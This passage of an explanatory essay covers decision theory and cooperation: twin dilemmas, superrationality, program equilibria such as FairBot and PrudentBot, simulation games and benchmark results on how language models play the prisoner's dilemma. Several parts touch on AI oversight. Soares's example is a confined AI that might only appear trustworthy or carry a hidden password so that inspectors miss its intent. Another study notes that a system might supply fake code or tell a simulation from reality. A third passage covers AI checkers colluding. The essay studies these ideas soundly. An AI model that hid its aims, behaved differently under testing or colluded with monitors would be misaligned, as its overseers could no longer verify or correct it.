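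The test replaces a question about logic with one about causes, which an experiment could answer. A researcher could toss a coin to decide which people sign a one-box contract before the predictor studies them, then check whether the predictor expects one-boxing more often from those who signed. If the researcher used a coin to decide who smokes, the smokers would get cancer no more often than the others.

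An agent could also play practice rounds of Newcomb's problem with toy money. She might choose on a whim in one round and by counting the letters in a sentence in the next. If the opaque box is full whenever she takes only that box and empty whenever she takes both, the prediction is evidently not based on a fixed trait such as eye colour. But the predictor might be accurate only with real money, or only with toy money, so the practice rounds need to resemble the case she cares about.

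Passing the precommitment test is good evidence of dependence, but the test can miss it. Suppose a follower of CDT is offered a contract that would bind it to cooperate but would not bind its distant twin. It would refuse to sign, however similar the twin was, because signing would break the link between their choices, just as rewriting its program would. If the twin received the same offer, the decision whether to sign would be another twin dilemma. The test works for predictors because they can respond to the contract.

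### How strong the dependence must be

Perfect twins and perfect predictors are rare, so an agent needs to know how much dependence is enough. Let *p* be the probability that the twin's act matches hers, whichever act she chooses. In the $1,000,000 game, cooperating is worth

*p* × $1,000,000

and defecting is worth

(1 − *p*) × $1,001,000 + *p* × $1,000.

Cooperating is worth more when *p* exceeds 0.5005. The threshold is the same in Newcomb's problem, so with these prizes a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough.

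With other payoffs, *p* must be much higher. Suppose each player gets +1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets +2 and a lone cooperator gets −1. Cooperating is then worth *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, and defecting is worth 2(1 − *p*), so cooperating is better only when *p* exceeds 0.75. Psychologists who study how perceived likeness affects cooperation call this value the game's similarity threshold.

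The two games differ in how much a player gives up by cooperating and how much the other gains from it. Finnveden measures one agent's influence on another by a difference between two probabilities:

*d* = P(he cooperates | she cooperates) − P(he cooperates | she defects)

Suppose she loses *c* by cooperating and gains *b* if he cooperates. She should cooperate when *d* × *b* is greater than *c*, where *d* is the probability that he cooperates if she does, minus the probability that he cooperates if she doesn't. If his act matches hers with probability *p* whichever she chooses, *d* = 2*p* − 1.

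| Cost of cooperating | Value of the other's cooperation | *d* must exceed | *p* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
| $1 | $10 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| $1 | $3 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A low threshold is easy to meet, but it is hard to verify that *p* meets it. If *p* were 0.75, an agent could distinguish it from a coin toss after about 16 observed rounds, by the common standard of two standard errors. If *p* were 0.5005, she would need about four million rounds. In high-stakes cases the record will usually be too short, so she will have to rely on what she knows about how the other party decides.

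### Matching for other reasons

In these calculations, *p* has to describe what the other party would do under each of the agent's choices, not how often the two have matched in the past. Suppose that two players each cooperate 90% of the time, independently of each other. Their acts match in 82% of rounds, which is above the 0.75 threshold of the last game in the table. But *d* is zero because neither player's behaviour depends on the other's, so cooperating is worth 0.8 to either of them and defecting is worth 1.8.

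Comparing the two conditional probabilities exposes this mistake but not a shared cause. Suppose half of all towns raise trusting people, who cooperate 95% of the time, and the other half raise suspicious people, who cooperate 5% of the time. Players always meet someone from their own town. Across all the towns, a cooperator's partner cooperates 90.5% of the time and a defector's partner only 9.5%, so *d* appears to be 0.81.

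A player who knows that she comes from a trusting town can expect her partner to cooperate with probability 0.95 whether or not she cooperates. The correlation between their choices came entirely from the towns, so once she knows her own town, her choice gives her no further evidence about his. Followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all defect in her position.

EDT and FDT disagree about someone who doesn't know which town she comes from. If she follows EDT, her own cooperation is evidence that she and her partner had a trusting upbringing. If she follows FDT, she treats the upbringing like the lesion, because it influenced both players but involved no calculation of what either would decide. She would then cooperate only if growing up in the same town had also given them the same way of reasoning about the game, which she cannot learn from the correlation alone.

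### Superrationality

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that players don't need a shared history if they are rational enough. A superrational player, in his terms, assumes that the other players are superrational too, and that all superrational players who face the same problem will choose the same strategy. She cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason as the agent who cooperates with her twin.

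Agents with the same strategy don't always do the same thing. In Hofstadter's "platonia dilemma", a trillionaire tells 20 people that one of them will receive a billion dollars if that person alone sends a telegram by noon the next day. If all 20 reasoned to a definite answer, they would all send telegrams or all stay silent, and nobody would win. The superrational strategy is for each person to send one with probability 1/20, which gives about a 38% chance that someone wins.

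Superrationality has not become a standard model in game theory. One objection is that a defender of CDT can accept that two perfectly rational players will reach the same answer and still maintain that the answer is to defect. To conclude, as Hofstadter does, that she should cooperate, a player has to treat the answer that rationality gives as something her own deliberation can still settle. CDT and FDT disagree about whether she should.

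He also assumes a lot about the other players. Evidence that someone is intelligent or good at game theory doesn't show that he is superrational, and many good game theorists would defect. But a player doesn't need to be certain that her opponent is superrational. If a fraction *r* of possible opponents are superrational and the rest always defect, then *d* equals *r*. In the $1,000,000 game she should cooperate if more than one opponent in a thousand is superrational, but in the game with a threshold of 0.75, more than half would have to be.

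People with similar characters can also reason differently at the last step of an argument. Suppose two friends both reason that they are alike and will therefore both cooperate. One then notices that, if her friend is going to cooperate, she would do better to defect. If he takes this step too, both defect. If he doesn't, she defects and he cooperates, although they agreed on every earlier step. Evidence of similarity therefore has to cover how each person responds to noticing the similarity. Two people who have never heard of the twin dilemma may be more alike in this respect than two philosophers who disagree about it.

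Even an exact copy can choose differently if it receives different information. Suppose an agent sees a light that means her copy has already decided, while the copy saw no such light. The light might change her decision, because some people become more willing to defect once they think of the other's choice as settled. A difference in the colour of their hats would probably not affect either decision.

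The same problem is much harder when an agent knows almost nothing about the others. Evidential cooperation in large worlds is the proposal that an agent should compromise with the values of distant agents who make decisions similarly to her. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that this can guide the choices of humans or early AI systems. He sketches a model in which agents are probably much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. If he is right, the correlation is strongest among agents who already want the same things and so have the least to gain from compromise.

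### Dependence in one direction

What each party has seen can also make a dependence stronger in one direction than the other. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol sitting in a circle, with Carol on Alice's right and Bob on her left. Each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right, but usually learns first whether that person has paid. The three reason alike, so at first each treats their own choice as evidence about the others. Once Alice has seen what Carol did, her own choice gives her little more evidence about Carol, but it still gives her some about Bob, whose choice she hasn't seen.

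Only Bob can send money to Alice, so she has a reason to pay Carol if doing so makes it more likely that Bob will pay her. This is true whether or not Alice has any influence on Carol. Finnveden concludes that an agent following EDT should benefit those who think they can influence that agent, provided that the chain of influence eventually forms a circle.

This affects what evidence is worth buying. In a second version, sending $3 costs the sender $1. Alice thinks she is equally likely to have complete influence over Bob or none. Bob is equally unsure about Carol, and Carol about Alice. The three uncertainties are independent. If Alice always pays Carol, she gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. For 10 cents, she can find out whether any one of the three links exists before she decides.

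Alice does better to check whether Carol influences her than whether she influences Bob. If she pays only when Carol influences her, Bob will reason in the same way and pay only when Alice influences him. He then pays in every case where her choice makes a difference, and her average gain is 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.90. If she instead checks the more obvious link, her own influence over Bob, and pays only when it exists, Bob will pay only when he influences Carol. He then pays Alice in only half of the cases in which she influences him, and her average gain falls to 0.25 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 − $0.10 = $0.15.

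These figures assume that the players choose their policies in advance and that nobody is predicting anyone. Finnveden expects the conclusions to need many more caveats without that second assumption.

### When one side understands the other better

An agent can be easy to predict but unable to tell how the predictor will behave. This does her no harm in Newcomb's problem, because she is told how the predictor uses its prediction. But in a bargain, she may have to work out for herself whether a stronger party's behaviour depends on her choice.

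Soares considers an AI system that wants only to make paperclips. The humans who have confined it hope to release it in exchange for half of the universe's resources. He doubts that they could keep control of such a system, but supposes for the sake of argument that they can. They examine it, don't fully understand it, and guess that there is a 50% chance it will keep the bargain. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which they prefer to the alternatives, so they let it out.

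However, they would have released any system that looked the same to them. A system that looked the same but meant to betray them would have had the same chance of release and would end up with twice as many paperclips. Even if their estimate is well calibrated across all such systems, it gives this one no reason to keep its word, because their decision did not depend on what it would do.

A system that could gain its freedom only by being understood would have a reason to make itself easy to understand, but Soares thinks it would have a stronger reason to only appear that way. It might contain a hidden password and cooperate only with parties that can find it. An inspector more capable than humans would find the password and could trade with the system, while humans would see some complicated machinery in a mind that otherwise looked trustworthy.

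Limited ability does not always prevent a deal. In the comments on Soares's post, a reader recalls that Yudkowsky once expected smart players to cooperate with less capable ones, even in rounds that only the smart players knew were unobserved, because the less capable players would foresee a policy of defecting in those rounds and respond to it. Yudkowsky replies that he meant players who couldn't compute which rounds were unobserved but could otherwise simulate their opponents faithfully, not players as limited as humans.

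Partial evidence may also be enough if the weaker party asks for less. Let *q* be the chance that the humans release a system that would betray them, and *q* + *d* the chance that they release one that would give them a share *s* of the resources. The system does better by being the kind that pays if

(*q* + *d*)(1 − *s*) > *q*, which means that *d* > *qs*/(1 − *s*).

When the share is one half, *d* has to exceed *q*, so the humans must be more than twice as likely to release a system that would hand over the share as one that would not. When the share is one millionth, they need only be about one part in a million more likely to release it. In a related objection, another commenter accepts that decision theory gives such a system no reason to hand over a large part of the universe, but thinks it fairly likely that the system would spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources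 on what existing humans want.

Soares also considered an even smaller concession, a single star system, which he puts at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable resources. He thinks the AI could become confident enough to refuse even that, because it could study how the humans had inspected it and see that they had looked in the wrong place. He argues that what matters to the system is whether the humans could tell what its own code implied and would have decided differently if it had implied something else, not whether people approve trustworthy systems more often than untrustworthy ones, which they may well do. The calculation above shows how little sensitivity a small concession requires, but the system would already have watched the inspection when it judged how sensitive the humans' decision was.

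A third commenter suggests that the weaker party need not do the checking itself. If reality contains other branches in which humans learned to build trustworthy AI, those humans might reward a system that had treated their counterparts well. Soares replies that these survivors would have trouble working out which system had killed their counterparts. It might have wanted paperclips, giant gold obelisks or many other things, so the survivors would have to divide their rewards among all the possibilities.

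## What can agents establish by reading or running each other's programs?

The humans in Soares's example could not tell by inspecting the AI system whether it would keep its word. Game theorists have also studied the opposite extreme, in which each side can see exactly how the other decides. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that acts for her and can read the other program's code before acting. Suppose the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one program defects, its player gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

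### Comparing the text

A program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can read. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) uses this double role to make cooperation stable in a game played only once. His program compares its own text with the other program's, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. When both players submit this program, each gets 2. A player who submits a different program faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. Even a follower of CDT has reason to submit the program if she expects the other player to do so, because the text she submits causally affects what his program does.

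The method works in any game. Each player has a threat point, which is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. Tennenholtz shows that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach through some choice of strategies, as long as nobody gets less than her threat point. The players all submit the same text, which sets out what each should do and how to punish anyone who submits something else. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the threat point is 1, so in one equilibrium the first player always cooperates and the second defects half the time, for average payoffs of 1 and 2.5. Reading each other's code lets players enforce an agreement, but it doesn't determine which one they reach.

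The comparison is also very fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that both programs defect if one copy contains a stray comment, or if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call the program CliqueBot and compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of approved variants, but she would have to work out in advance which ones deserve cooperation. Two programs can compute the same function without sharing a line of text, so CliqueBot misses most cases of logical dependence.

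### Proving that the other will cooperate

If two programs each run the other to see what it does, each run starts another and neither program ever acts. Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, a program that instead searches for a proof, from the standard axioms for arithmetic (Peano Arithmetic), that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise it defects. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

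Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This result is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and one might expect both searches for a proof to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and all of them either gave the wrong answer at first or gave an invalid argument for the right one.

The proof uses Löb's theorem, as in the five-and-ten problem. Under this theorem, a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. For two FairBots with differently written code, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

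1. If B is provable, the first FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, so A is true.
2. If A is provable, the second FairBot will find a proof and cooperate, so B is true.
3. If "A and B" is provable, then A is provable and B is provable.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true.
5. Steps 1 to 4 use only the two programs' code and elementary logic, so Peano Arithmetic can prove the statement in step 4.
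6. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can also prove "A and B".
7. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof that it is looking for, and both cooperate.

This result depends on FairBot needing a proof to cooperate but not to defect. The two programs don't need to share a programming language, or even exactly the same axioms. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also considers a mirror image of FairBot called CupodBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. By the same argument, two CupodBots defect against each other.

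Duclaux and colleagues also solve the previously open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout FairBot's code gives CupodBot, and the same swap turns any valid proof into another valid proof of the same length. The two must therefore act in opposite ways when they meet. Since FairBot never cooperates with a defector, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

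Critch uses FairBot to question causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run on computers in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. As in the twin dilemma, causal reasoning favours printing "defect" while the other prints "cooperate". But no program can achieve that against FairBot, because FairBot cooperates only if it can prove from its opponent's code that the opponent will cooperate.

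### Checking whether cooperation is conditional

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It easily finds a proof that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too and gets 2, when it could have got 3 by defecting. FairBot checks whether its opponent will cooperate, but not whether the opponent would still cooperate if FairBot defected.

Barasz and colleagues think that cooperating with CooperateBot is a real fault, and that it looks like kindness only because people imagine CooperateBot as a person. They describe someone with a cold who would prefer to stay at home. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that cooperates, but nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by going out and infecting her friends.

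A program could try to test for dependence by searching for a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes such a program, CIMCIC, and two copies of it cooperate. But this "if" is again the material conditional, which is also true whenever its second clause is true, so CIMCIC also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates.

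A related program, DIMCID, defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against every program once its search is long enough, although its inventors expected it to cooperate with CooperateBot. If there were a proof that DIMCID defects, "I cooperate" would be provably false, so the conditional would be provable whatever the opponent did. DIMCID would then find a proof of the conditional and defect. Since a proof that DIMCID defects would make it defect, Löb's theorem implies that such a proof exists.

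Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot checks its opponent's behaviour towards a third program instead. It cooperates only if it can prove two things:

- The opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PrudentBot searches for the second proof in a stronger system, which adds the consistency of Peano Arithmetic as an axiom. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and we can only show that no such proof exists by assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, since an inconsistent system can prove anything. Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent.

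CooperateBot fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot passes, so PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that FairBot will cooperate with it. FairBot searches for the same proof about PrudentBot, so the Löb argument applies and both cooperate. PrudentBot also provably defects against DefectBot, so two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

| Payoff to | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against FairBot |
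|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A program of this general type needs the third party. Barasz and colleagues define a class of "modal agents", which act only on what they can prove about how programs behave. They show that if such an agent considers only its opponent's behaviour towards itself, and provably cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Because the agent provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot provably cooperates in return, as CooperateBot always does, so the agent cannot distinguish the two. To find out whether an opponent's cooperation is conditional, the agent has to consider how that opponent would treat a program that acts differently.

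PrudentBot checks its opponent's behaviour against only one such program, DefectBot. An opponent that defects against the exact text of DefectBot and cooperates with everything else passes both checks. PrudentBot then cooperates with it, although PrudentBot could have defected and received 3. The second check shows that the opponent's behaviour varies, but not that it varies with what PrudentBot does.

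No program does best against every opponent, because an opponent can reward or punish any feature of the program's code. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, and so defects against PrudentBot because PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. They doubt that anything like TrollBot would arise naturally. A more ordinary limitation is that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot also fails to reach mutual cooperation with some slower-moving variants of FairBot.

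### When proofs have to be short

The FairBot described so far may search through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do. Critch studies a version, FairBot_k, that considers only proofs of up to about k characters. If k is very small, FairBot_k finds no proof and defects even against its own copy. To analyse large k, Critch needed a new version of Löb's theorem.

Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose the system can prove that, for every k, if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true. Critch shows that the system can then prove p(k) for every k above some threshold, provided that f grows fast enough. If checking proofs is efficient, f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the space needed to write k down. Now let p(k) be "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" and let f(k) = k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters,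 FairBot_k finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds. Two copies therefore cooperate whenever k is large enough. Critch extends the result to programs with different code and different limits, as long as each searches further when its opponent's code is longer.

The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value. Even above the threshold, the search is finite but far too long to run. Duclaux and colleagues therefore prove what each pair of programs would do instead of running them, and check every step with the proof assistant Lean.

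Limiting proof length causes more trouble for PrudentBot. Duclaux and colleagues define a version that has to complete both of its proofs within k characters. To show that FairBot_k would defect against DefectBot, this bounded PrudentBot must prove that a search through all proofs of up to k characters finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and that may take more than k characters. Whether the proof fits is tied to the unsolved problem in logic of how long a proof must be to show that a system has no contradictions up to a given length. The bounded PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with its own copy if the proof fits, and defects against both otherwise. So a program with limited resources can establish that another will cooperate with it, but nobody knows whether it can establish within the same limit that this cooperation is conditional.

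### Running the other program

Programs that simulate each other can avoid an endless regress if each occasionally acts without running the other. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's action.

Suppose two players submit this program with ε = 0.05. The first program has a 5% chance of cooperating at once. Otherwise it runs the second, which has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs the first again, and so on. The chain contains exactly *n* runs with probability

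0.95ⁿ⁻¹ × 0.05

and its average length is 1/0.05 = 20 runs. The chance that it goes beyond 100 runs is about 0.6%. The last run in the chain always cooperates, the run before it copies that result, and cooperation passes back up to the first program. Both programs therefore cooperate, and neither has to prove anything.

This protection against regress has a small drawback. Oesterheld's program still cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so it averages 0.95 and DefectBot averages 1.10. An opponent that always cooperates does better than DefectBot, getting 2. By cooperating, the opponent raises the probability that Oesterheld's program cooperates from ε to 1, so in Finnveden's terms *d* = 1 − ε. Cooperating is the opponent's better choice in this game when *d* is above one half, so ε must be below one half. Like FairBot, however, the program also cooperates with CooperateBot.

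Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, stress that programs of this type respond the same way to any two opponents that behave identically, so rewording an opponent's code makes no difference. In a 2022 note, Oesterheld finds that his simulation program cooperates with FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot. Players who want to cooperate don't have to agree beforehand on which of these methods to use.

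With more than two players, it is harder to ensure that the programs stop. In a three-player game, a run that doesn't cooperate outright has to start two more, so each run starts 2(1 − ε) new runs on average. If ε is below one half, this average is above 1, and the number of runs may grow without end. The programs can prevent this by sharing a sequence of random numbers, which lets them all stop at the same depth. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to more than two players, and to games in which a player has to know another's private information before she can cooperate with him.

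### When one side can pay to simulate the other

In practice, one side may be much easier to simulate than the other, and simulation may be expensive. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) imagine that Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, she loses all her savings and Bobble gains $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect, so she declines.

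Bobble then shares some of the code. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the assistant and find out what it will do. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are as follows.

| | Assistant cooperates | Assistant defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts it blindly | Alice 25, Bobble 25 | Alice −100, Bobble 150 |
| Alice walks out | Both 0 | Both 0 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | Alice 18, Bobble 25 | Alice −7, Bobble 0 |

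If Alice always simulated, Bobble would always cooperate, so simulating would waste her money. If she never simulated, Bobble would defect. In the cooperative equilibrium, both sides therefore randomise. Suppose Alice trusts Bobble without simulating with probability *t*, and simulates otherwise. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating and an average of $150,000 × *t* by defecting, which are equal when *t* = 1/6. If Bobble defects with probability *q*, Alice saves $7,000 by not simulating but loses an average of $100,000 × *q*, so she is indifferent when *q* = 7%. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. But there is still an equilibrium in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks out.

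In this equilibrium, Alice simulates five times in six at any cost between zero and $20,000, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent. Within that range, a lower cost makes Bobble defect less often. Above $20,000, simulation is never worth the cost.

Kovařík and colleagues prove a more general result for games where lack of trust is the only obstacle, meaning that both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the simulated player could commit to an action. If simulating lowers the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount, these games have a new equilibrium that both players prefer to every ordinary one.

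Other games give less encouraging results. When one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. In some games it helps only the simulated player, because the simulator has to treat the choice it has seen as fixed and respond to it. Simulation can also hurt both players. Suppose two people could start a business that earns each of them 100, and one of them will protect the profits with a four-letter password. The other could gain 200 by stealing the money, but a wrong guess means prison. With 456,976 possible passwords, he wouldn't try. But if he could easily simulate his partner's choice of password, he would steal the money, so his partner would refuse to start the business.

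These results assume that a simulation reveals exactly what the simulated agent will do, including the outcome of any random choice. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) considers simulations that reveal only probabilities. In its trust game, Alice and Bob each get 20 if she trusts his robot and it cooperates. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses 100 and he gains 100. If she learns only that the robot will defect with probability *q*, trusting it is better for her than walking away with 0 when 20(1 − *q*) − 100*q* is above zero, which requires *q* to be below 1/6. If Bob expects her to simulate, he can set *q* just below 1/6. Trusting the robot is then worth almost nothing to her, so she cannot recover the cost of the simulation.

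The result changes if Alice can also trust the robot partially. Partial trust gains her and Bob 10 each if the robot cooperates, and transfers 25 from her to Bob if it defects. She then prefers full trust only if *q* is below 2/17. Bob earns about 29 by keeping *q* just below that level, but at most about 14 if Alice trusts the robot only partially. Full trust is now worth about 6 to Alice, which can cover the cost of a simulation if that cost is low.

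Simulation also requires that the simulated program is the one that will act later, and that it cannot tell whether it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues note that the other side might supply fake code or change the code after sharing it, and that more capable AI systems may find it easier to tell a simulation from reality.

### Seeing only part of a program

Most real agents see only part of how another agent decides. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program probabilities for which program it is facing, instead of the opponent's code. They prove that this information doesn't change the possible equilibrium outcomes of the original game if each player can always change what her program does without changing what the other side sees. The hidden password in Soares's example would allow such a change. Testing a program on sample inputs has the same weakness if the program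 can tell the tests from the real interaction.

In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, eight programs, including FairBot, play a prisoner's dilemma. Each program cooperates only if it assigns a high enough probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. The probability it requires is its caution level. A signal removes some of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, and the researchers vary how much. With a caution level of 80% and signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium is mutual defection when the signal removes 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population evolves towards it. At a caution level of 50%, removing 14% is enough, while programs that require certainty need to know exactly whom they face. The thresholds depend on the choice of programs and on an assumption about the unsolved problem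 in logic. The researchers are mainly concerned with AI systems that are supposed to check each other's work, where such cooperation would be collusion.

Language models can write programs of this sort. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well leading models predict and classify the strategies in other programs, and had them submit their own programs to play in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the strategies that emerged were cooperative, some maximised their own payoff, and some were deceptive even though the other side could read the code.

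## Do language models recognise that another's choice depends on theirs?

With language models, the twin dilemma is close to a real situation. Two copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. If they also receive the same prompt, they have the same probability of cooperating. A model can know this without reading the other's code if someone truthfully tells it that it is playing against a copy.

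A model that has this information may not realise that the copy's choice is linked to its own. If it does, it may still defect, as a follower of CDT does against her twin. The decision theory it endorses when asked may also differ from the one its choices fit. Researchers have measured understanding, behaviour and endorsement, but mostly in different models.

### Understanding the problems

The main test of understanding is DTBench (the Decision Theory Benchmark), which Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in 2024. It contains 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions about Newcomb-like problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the results, describes these problems as situations in which an agent's decisions give information about what similar agents will do.

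The 407 capability questions have objectively correct answers. For example, a model might be asked what EDT recommends in a given situation, which it can answer correctly whether or not it favours EDT. The other 130 questions concern attitudes, such as whether the model recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. These don't count towards the score because they have no correct answers.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the capability questions right, while random guessing would get 40%. The researchers used another Anthropic model, Opus 5, for any questions that Fable 5 refused to answer. A second expert independently checked every question, and the researchers expect that perfect reasoning would score 100% or very close to it. The capability questions therefore have little room left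 to distinguish the best models.

A high score shows that a model can work out what follows from a dependence described in the question, but not that it could discover one from evidence, as an agent would have to do with a stranger who merely resembles her. The researchers also ran the models at their highest reasoning effort, and a model in everyday use may reason much more briefly.

### Playing against "another player"

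Recent models almost always defect in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a small Qwen model and the older GPT-4o in four games where selfish choices leave everyone worse off. Without any mechanism to support cooperation, all the recent models consistently defected, usually 100% of the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in a three-player game, where it contributed only about a fifth of the time.

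A model could recognise dependence and still defect here, because the prompts describe the opponent only as "another player" and instruct the model to maximise its own points. The researchers tried every pairing of models, including each model with itself, but the prompt didn't mention this. Even a follower of EDT or FDT would usually defect if she knew nothing about her opponent.

One of Gemini's answers shows where a dependence would enter the calculation. Each player chooses a probability of cooperating and gets 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Gemini let *p* be its own probability of cooperating and *q* the other player's, and worked out its expected payoff as

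2*q* + 1 − *p*

Gemini then treated *q* as outside its control and set *p* to zero, which is correct against an ordinary stranger. If the other player were a copy with the same prompt, *q* would equal *p*, so the payoff would be 1 + *p* and Gemini would do best by cooperating with certainty. Gemini could use the same algebra in both cases, but it would have to decide whether to treat *q* as varying with *p*.

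The same models cooperated much more when the rules made the other player's behaviour respond to theirs. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the average payoffs so that 0 stands for universal defection and 1 for universal cooperation. The models scored 0.07 in the unmodified games, 0.59 when they played the same opponent repeatedly, 0.70 when they could delegate their choice to a mediator that acted according to how many players had delegated, and 0.80 when they could sign contracts that attached payments to each act. These links are causal or contractual, so causal decision theory (CDT) can also recommend cooperating. The low score in the unmodified games therefore doesn't come from a general unwillingness to cooperate.

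### Playing against a similar opponent

Those prompts didn't tell the model how similar the other player was to it. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models this information, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and asked each model to make its choice in the prisoner's dilemma ten times at each level of similarity. At this stage, they didn't tell the models how the similarity had been measured.

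Six of the nine models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5) always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. The first three switched abruptly, while Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.20 changed over several levels. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell back to zero as similarity rose further. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection throughout.

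The models' written reasoning helps to explain these differences. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whom it could not influence, which is the causal argument for defecting. Other models read the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did. Most often they assumed that the other player would defect in the remaining cases, which makes cooperation worthwhile above 50% with the payoffs given earlier. A few assumed that the other player would make the opposite choice in those cases, which raises the threshold to 75%. So two models can agree that the choices are correlated and still act differently at a score of 60%.

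Kundu and colleagues also had another language model classify the reasons given in these texts. Maximising one's own payoff was an important reason at every level of similarity. Superrational reasoning, in Hofstadter's sense, became more common as the similarity score rose and appeared in up to 96% of the texts. Concern for the players' combined welfare was mostly absent. This suggests that the models cooperated because they expected to gain from it, although a model's written reasoning may not fully reflect what produced its choice.

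A model's cooperation may depend less on whether the other player is the same model than on whether it will reason in the same way. Kundu and colleagues cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln in which models learned whether the other player would reach the same conclusion as them. Cooperation varied with whether the models expected the other player to reason as they did, rather than with which model it was.

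### Telling evidence from a label

A similarity score gives a reason to cooperate only if it is evidence about how the other player will choose in this game. To test whether models notice this, the researchers told them where the score came from. Some scores supposedly came from questions about Newcomb-like problems or moral dilemmas, and others from personality tests or difficult exam questions. Two came from die rolls and coin tosses, which should reveal nothing about how anyone plays a prisoner's dilemma.

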